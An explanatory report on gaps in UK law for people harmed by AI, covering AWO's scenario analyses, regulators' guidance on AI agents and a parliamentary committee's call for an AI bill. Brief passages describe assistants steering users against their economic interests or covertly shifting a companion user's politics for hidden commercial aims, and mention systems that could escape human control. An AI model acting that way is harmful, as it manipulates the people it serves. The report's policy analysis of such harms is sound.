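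MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes AWO and Ada's overall verdict as "no meaningful protection", while Wiggin quotes it as "insufficient protection". Wiggin's version fits the details better because AWO did find laws that apply to parts of each scenario, although they were an "awkward fit" and their effect was uncertain.

### When the user chooses the tool

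AWO used much the same method in 2023 and 2025, and some of its results were similar. Both times, it found that data protection law covered a great deal in principle but did not give people information about what had happened in their own case.

The DWP chatbot and the legal-advice assistant are the easiest to compare, because both could give the same person the same wrong answer about the same benefit. If the answer comes from the chatbot, she can ask the department for compensation and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman through her MP. If it comes from the assistant, she may have to show that a developer or a small legal centre was careless by a standard that no court has settled. The legal centre may also not be worth suing. In a September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised how freely large AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their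 systems, which often have less money and are not best placed to prevent the harm.

In the other three scenarios, the user deals directly with the company that provides the assistant, without an organisation like the legal centre. This removes much of the protection AWO found in 2023, because many legal rights depend on a decision about a person, such as one made by an employer, a lender or the DWP. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, for example, and the UK GDPR requires safeguards for significant automated decisions. An assistant often only gives advice that the user then follows. When it does act, for instance by buying shares, it is unclear whether the law should treat the purchase as the company's decision or the user's.

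People are also less likely to suspect a tool of harming them if they chose it. A worker whose hours fall may blame the new shift software because she never asked for it, while someone who chose a wellbeing assistant may think it is the only thing that helps.

The companion case is the hardest for AWO's approach. Someone whose politics have shifted probably agrees with his new opinions and doesn't want to complain. The people who suffer from his intolerance have no contract with the company and cannot see the conversations, so individual redress is almost useless to them. Some readers will also doubt that the law should intervene, because friends and newspapers change people's politics too. Smakman accepts that such influence is not new, but she worries that a commercial company could exert it on a vast scale through personal conversations, possibly while promoting hidden interests. That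 is a reasonable distinction, but a court would still need a way to separate manipulation from persuasion.

### The regulators' reply

In March 2026, regulators set out how existing law applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people as well as answering questions. Of Ada's assistants, the one for purchasing and investing is plainly an agent, but a companion that only talks may not be.

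On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, published guidance for businesses called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, test the agent, keep a person checking its work and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

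Three weeks later, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom, published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). In it, the four regulators agree that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". They give the example of a retailer's assistant that recommends products, arranges refunds and offers store credit. The ICO might examine the assistant's use of customer data and the FCA its credit offers, while the CMA could act if it misled customers about refunds. Ofcom might become involved if the assistant searched other websites.

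This makes it harder for a company to blame its software, and it is most useful in the purchasing scenario. One of the CMA's examples is a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals. The CMA expects the business to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper that the CMA published alongside the guidance, adds that an agent that steers people against their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law and to order redress, so a user would not always have to sue.

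There is also some evidence that existing law could do more if regulators enforced it. AIAL found that the companion apps' policies left out information that UK and EU law already requires. In 2023, according to an explainer by the Ada Lovelace Institute, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned the companion app Replika over breaches of the GDPR and risks to children and vulnerable people. The UK GDPR comes from the same EU law.

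AWO argued that people would find the law hard to use, not that assistants were outside it, and the regulators confirm some of the reasons. The DRCF accepts that agents may become "black boxes" and that a user may find it difficult to contest an agent's refusal of a refund. Its retail example also involves a threshold, because Ofcom's online safety duties would apply only if the assistant's activity counted as searching more than one website or database, which depends on the facts of each case. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA says that agents also raise new questions about whether the current consumer protections are "fit for purpose".

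The DRCF's paper addresses the wellbeing and companion scenarios much less fully. Consumer law mainly protects people's economic interests, and the medicines regulator, which handles medical devices, is not a DRCF member. The paper also leaves out wider harms to society because they fall outside the DRCF members' remits. These would seem to include a companion's effect on politics.

Neither document changes the law. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, although the consumer law behind it is, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The joint paper is a contribution to debate, not a statement of policy. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* observes that applying several sets of rules to one agent creates coordination problems that sectoral regulation was not designed to handle. SCL's *When AI Acts* warns lawyers that even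 within data protection, agents make it much harder to establish which company is legally responsible for the data.

Wiggin reported that when Ada published the 2025 analysis, it planned to work with others on concrete recommendations over the following months. An earlier briefing from the think tank Interface, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), suggests one direction. Produced in cooperation with Ada, it draws lessons about AI agents from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under that Act, when an authorised car drives itself, the company behind the system is generally responsible for how it drives, rather than the person in the driving seat. A similar rule for assistants would relieve users of some of the burden of spotting mistakes, at least when the assistant acts for them, but it would be harder to apply to a companion that only talks.

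## How Ada used the findings and how government and Parliament answered

The Ada Lovelace Institute used AWO's 2023 ratings to argue that the white paper's plan would leave many people unprotected. Its report, *Regulating AI in the UK*, came out on 18 July 2023 and contained 18 recommendations, the first five of which dealt with the kinds of gap AWO had found. Since then the government has promised an AI bill but not introduced one.

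### Three tests and 18 recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute set three tests for the government's plan. The first, coverage, was whether the white paper's five principles would apply across the whole economy, including workplaces, shops and government departments that have no regulator of their own. The second, capability, was whether regulators, and others such as unions and charities, had the powers and money to make the principles work. The third, urgency, was whether protection would arrive in time. The government expected the first version of its framework in mid-2024, and Ada thought companies would have built risky new models into everyday products by then.

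AWO's work bears most directly on coverage, where Ada made five recommendations:

- The government should rethink the parts of the 2023 data bill that would make AI less safe. Besides loosening the rules on automated decisions, the bill would have confined most accountability duties to high-risk uses of data and limited the ICO's freedom to issue guidance without ministers.
- It should review people's rights under the UK GDPR and the Equality Act and legislate where they are too weak. Ada gave biometric technology as one area that might need new rights.
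- It should publish a single statement of the rights people have when organisations use AI. One model was the White House's "AI Bill of Rights", which had no legal force but set out some protections that US law already gave.
- It should explore an "AI ombudsman" to help people with complaints.
- It should say who will apply the five principles where no regulator has clear responsibility, perhaps by widening an existing regulator's remit or creating a "backstop regulator".

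Ada described the first four as a route to the "minimum viable standard" of protection. The fifth was meant to achieve the higher standard that the government had promised in its white paper.

AWO's doubts about the ICO and the EHRC also support Ada's recommendation, under capability, that the government greatly increase regulators' funding. Ada noted that regulators in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and medicines cost tens of millions of pounds a year or more. It expected AI to need money on a similar scale, but did not produce a detailed estimate. Most of the other recommendations, such as compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models, rest on other evidence, including two roundtables that Ada held with the ICO, the EHRC and AWO among those attending, a public survey, Ada's earlier research and papers commissioned by the government's Office for AI.

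### From three cases to the whole economy

AWO examined one employer, one lender and one government department. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that "large swathes" of the economy had little or no regulation of their own. That conclusion goes further than AWO's three cases, but it is reasonable because anyone can check which sectors have a regulator.

Ada was less careful in its summary, writing that AWO's analysis shows that safeguards "don't properly protect people". This is true of the shift worker, but it leaves out the mortgage applicant's good right to redress and free ombudsman. Ada also argued that the 2023 data bill would make a poor situation worse. That may well have been right, but AWO's ratings cannot show it, because AWO assumed that the bill had passed and published no ratings for the law without it.

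Two years later, Ada put the point more strongly. On 29 October 2025 Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, told MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AWO had found the mechanisms for using data rights and human rights "will not function in most cases for most people" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). He added that redress was very expensive and unlikely to succeed. In its published table, however, AWO rated enforcement practical in two cases out of three. Birtwistle's description fits people who have to go to court, but not the mortgage applicant, who can complain for free.

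### How an AI ombudsman would work

The ombudsman is the most original of the five proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute described a single office where anyone who thought AI had harmed them could complain, whether as a citizen, a consumer or a worker. The office would consider all the areas of law that might help, try to resolve the complaint and refer the person to the right regulator if it could not. It would also tell the government and regulators what kinds of harm people were reporting. Ada noted that ministers already planned an advice service and a testing scheme for businesses, but nothing similar for the public. It suggested starting with a pilot, which it thought would be fairly cheap.

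A free complaints service would mainly address AWO's last question, whether people can enforce their rights in practice. AWO rated enforcement "impractical" for the shift worker because she would need to go to a court or tribunal, and the service could spare her that cost. It would also give the ICO and the EHRC some of the information that AWO said they lacked.

An ombudsman would do less for people who never discover the harm. The mortgage applicant already has one, but she has no reason to suspect the lender's software. An ombudsman also would not help a worker whose shifts have simply become worse, unless Parliament gave her a right to better treatment or let the ombudsman decide what was fair as well as what was lawful. Elsewhere in its report, Ada addressed part of this problem by proposing that people should be able to learn the logic behind a specific decision about them, even if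 software made only part of it.

Ada also left the ombudsman's powers open. Its version would support people and refer them onwards. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) of 2 July, AWO's legal director, Ravi Naik, described a stronger body, comparing it to the Financial Ombudsman, "which has real teeth". If the shift worker's employer could ignore the ombudsman, she would be back at the tribunal. But an ombudsman that could order the employer to pay would have to be impartial, and Ada wanted one with a mandate to represent the individual. The ombudsman would probably have to choose between the two roles or give them to separate teams.

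### What ministers did next

The government answered the white paper consultation in February 2024. It kept the five principles as guidance without legal force, promised £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. It also accepted that the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need binding rules. The money partly addressed Ada's point about capability, although the sum was small for so many regulators.

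Labour won the election in July 2024. In the King's Speech on 17 July, the new government said it would seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). More than two years later, it had introduced no such bill.

Even if it had, the bill might not have helped the people in AWO's scenarios. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Shift-setting software is less advanced than ChatGPT, and the worker's complaint is mainly against her employer, not the developer.

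The 2025 Act met Ada's request on data protection only in part, keeping impact assessments but allowing many more automated decisions. Birtwistle expected the looser rules to make redress a bigger problem as more organisations automated their decisions.

### AWO's evidence to the Joint Committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House of Parliament, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. Naik was one of the inquiry's first two witnesses. He told the committee how AWO had tested the law against invented cases, and held up a colour-coded version of the ratings table, which had "a lot of red here and not much green". He spoke of four scenarios, but the 2023 table has three. From Ada's 18 recommendations he picked out the ombudsman, a plan for areas without a regulator, powers to deal with developers before they release a system, and compulsory reporting by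 developers of foundation models.

His most useful evidence was about the cost of suing. Taking a private company to court to uphold these rights can cost more than £1 million, he said. Most people can get legal aid to bring a human rights claim against a public body, but not to sue a company. Even if AWO worked for free, a client might be unable to go ahead, because "it's not our costs you have to worry about". In English civil cases the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, so a worker with a good case could lose her house if the judge ruled against her.

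Naik saw some value in existing law. Courts can order an organisation to comply with data protection law, and he cited Tanya O'Carroll's case against Meta, in which AWO had sought such an order. Clients often want a company to stop doing something, or to explain what it did, more than they want compensation. He praised the Financial Ombudsman but called it "an outlier", which matches the contrast between AWO's mortgage and workplace ratings.

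The other witness that day, David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London and the Alan Turing Institute, put more emphasis on enforcement. He said it was a scandal that the UK had not enforced its existing data protection, intellectual property and competition laws. He thought better transparency and accountability were the easiest gaps to fill. Naik disagreed because regulators were stretched and court cases were difficult. He thought a rule requiring accountability would achieve little if nobody could afford to use it.

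At his October session, Birtwistle cited Ada's latest survey, in which 72% of people said that regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. He also argued that clear rules could help people adopt AI. He said that a 2020 court judgment had set out what police forces must do to use facial recognition lawfully, but five years later forces were complaining that unclear law still kept them from using it well.

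### The minister's defence

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, defended the government's approach in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He mainly argued that the law should deal with harms, whatever technology causes them. An employer that discriminates breaks the Equality Act whether it relied on advanced AI, a simple formula or a biased manager. Similarly, the ICO protects people's privacy and does not regulate particular technologies.

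One exchange supports this argument. Lord Murray asked about a DWP algorithm for finding possible benefit fraud, which had produced discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was AI or only linear regression, a basic statistical method. A claimant whom the DWP wrongly suspected is harmed either way, but under an AI law she might have a remedy only if the algorithm met the law's definition of AI. Naik had already told the committee that nobody agreed on a definition and that UK statutes used inconsistent ones.

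Narayan also argued that ministers could act faster on specific problems. For example, they had noticed that the Online Safety Act might not cover some chatbots and had sought powers in another bill to close the gap. The government's AI Security Institute already tested advanced models before release and worked with developers to reduce the risks. He said it was better to guarantee people safeguards around automated decisions than to list in statute where they were allowed.

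AWO's results partly support the minister. The mortgage applicant had the best protection overall, and it came from financial regulation, not an AI statute. The government could try to give workers similar protection, for example through a stronger labour regulator and a free complaints service, without defining AI.

However, it has not done this, and a sector-by-sector approach works badly where a sector has no regulator. The approach also relies on somebody noticing the harm. Lord Murray pointed out that the DWP algorithm had come to the government's attention because campaign groups challenged it. Nearly three years after Ada asked for a review of people's rights, the MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan, the minister for AI, whether the government had completed an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, which a Commons committee had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen any single study of that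 kind and could speak with confidence only about his own department's areas.

Narayan was also cautious about redress. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people could go to court, complain to the ICO, report harmful content online or use employment law, but that some routes worked much better than others. He worried that regulators might not keep up with growing automation and mentioned a new fund to improve their AI skills. When Lord Murray asked how anyone checked that organisations were providing the safeguards on automated decisions, Narayan offered to write to the committee.

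### The committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but nobody coordinates the regulators, and the committee concluded that some people would be harmed without redress. People often do not know that AI has affected them, and those who do may be unable to find out why it produced a particular result.

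AWO had reached much the same conclusions in 2023. The committee also heard from academics, campaigners, regulators and technology companies, so the similarity is not proof that AWO's analysis shaped the report.

The committee proposed an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo counts 20 formal recommendations. The bill would set stricter rules for riskier systems, and the riskiest ones still allowed would need approval before anyone could provide or use them. Everyone in the supply chain for a high-risk system would have to take care appropriate to their role. Organisations using AI in ways that significantly affect people would have to say so and explain what they were using it for. Parliament would ban extremely powerful systems that could escape human control, as well as some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions.

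The duty to tell people about AI would strengthen the weakest part of the mortgage applicant's protection, and a ban on inferring emotions could stop a lender from judging her by her tone of voice. Other cases are less certain because the committee gave shopping and simple administrative tasks as examples of low-risk uses. The assistant that wastes its user's money in AWO's 2025 analysis might face only light rules, and a department could try to present a benefits chatbot as an administrative tool.

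The proposed regulator also differs from Ada's ombudsman because it would not necessarily give each person a free decision on their complaint. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". This would address AWO's second question, whether a regulator is likely to prevent the harm.

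### No reply and no bill by December 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister while the committee was finishing its inquiry. In July 2026 he promoted Narayan, the minister for AI, who now attends Cabinet. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond to AI. It was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That left open whether it would introduce a bill.

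The government had until 14 November to answer the Joint Committee. Three days later, campaigners wrote to Burnham to complain that no response had appeared. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) has ten signatories, including the heads of Public Law Project and Big Brother Watch but nobody from AWO or Ada. They want a bill that places duties on everyone involved in making and using AI, bans uses incompatible with human rights, creates an independent regulator and allows no exemptions that weaken people's rights. They also want the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which it has signed. They do not ask for an ombudsman, although the convention requires countries to provide remedies. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed "with no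 commitments".

On 18 November, a second committee added to the pressure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in AI regulation, including liability and redress. It focuses mainly on the most advanced models, and most of the other gaps involve matters such as access to models for testing, reports of serious incidents and the power to stop a dangerous system.

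On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The agreement could influence how companies build and test advanced models, but it would not give the shift worker a claim against her employer unless Parliament also changed the law. The government had still not introduced an AI bill.
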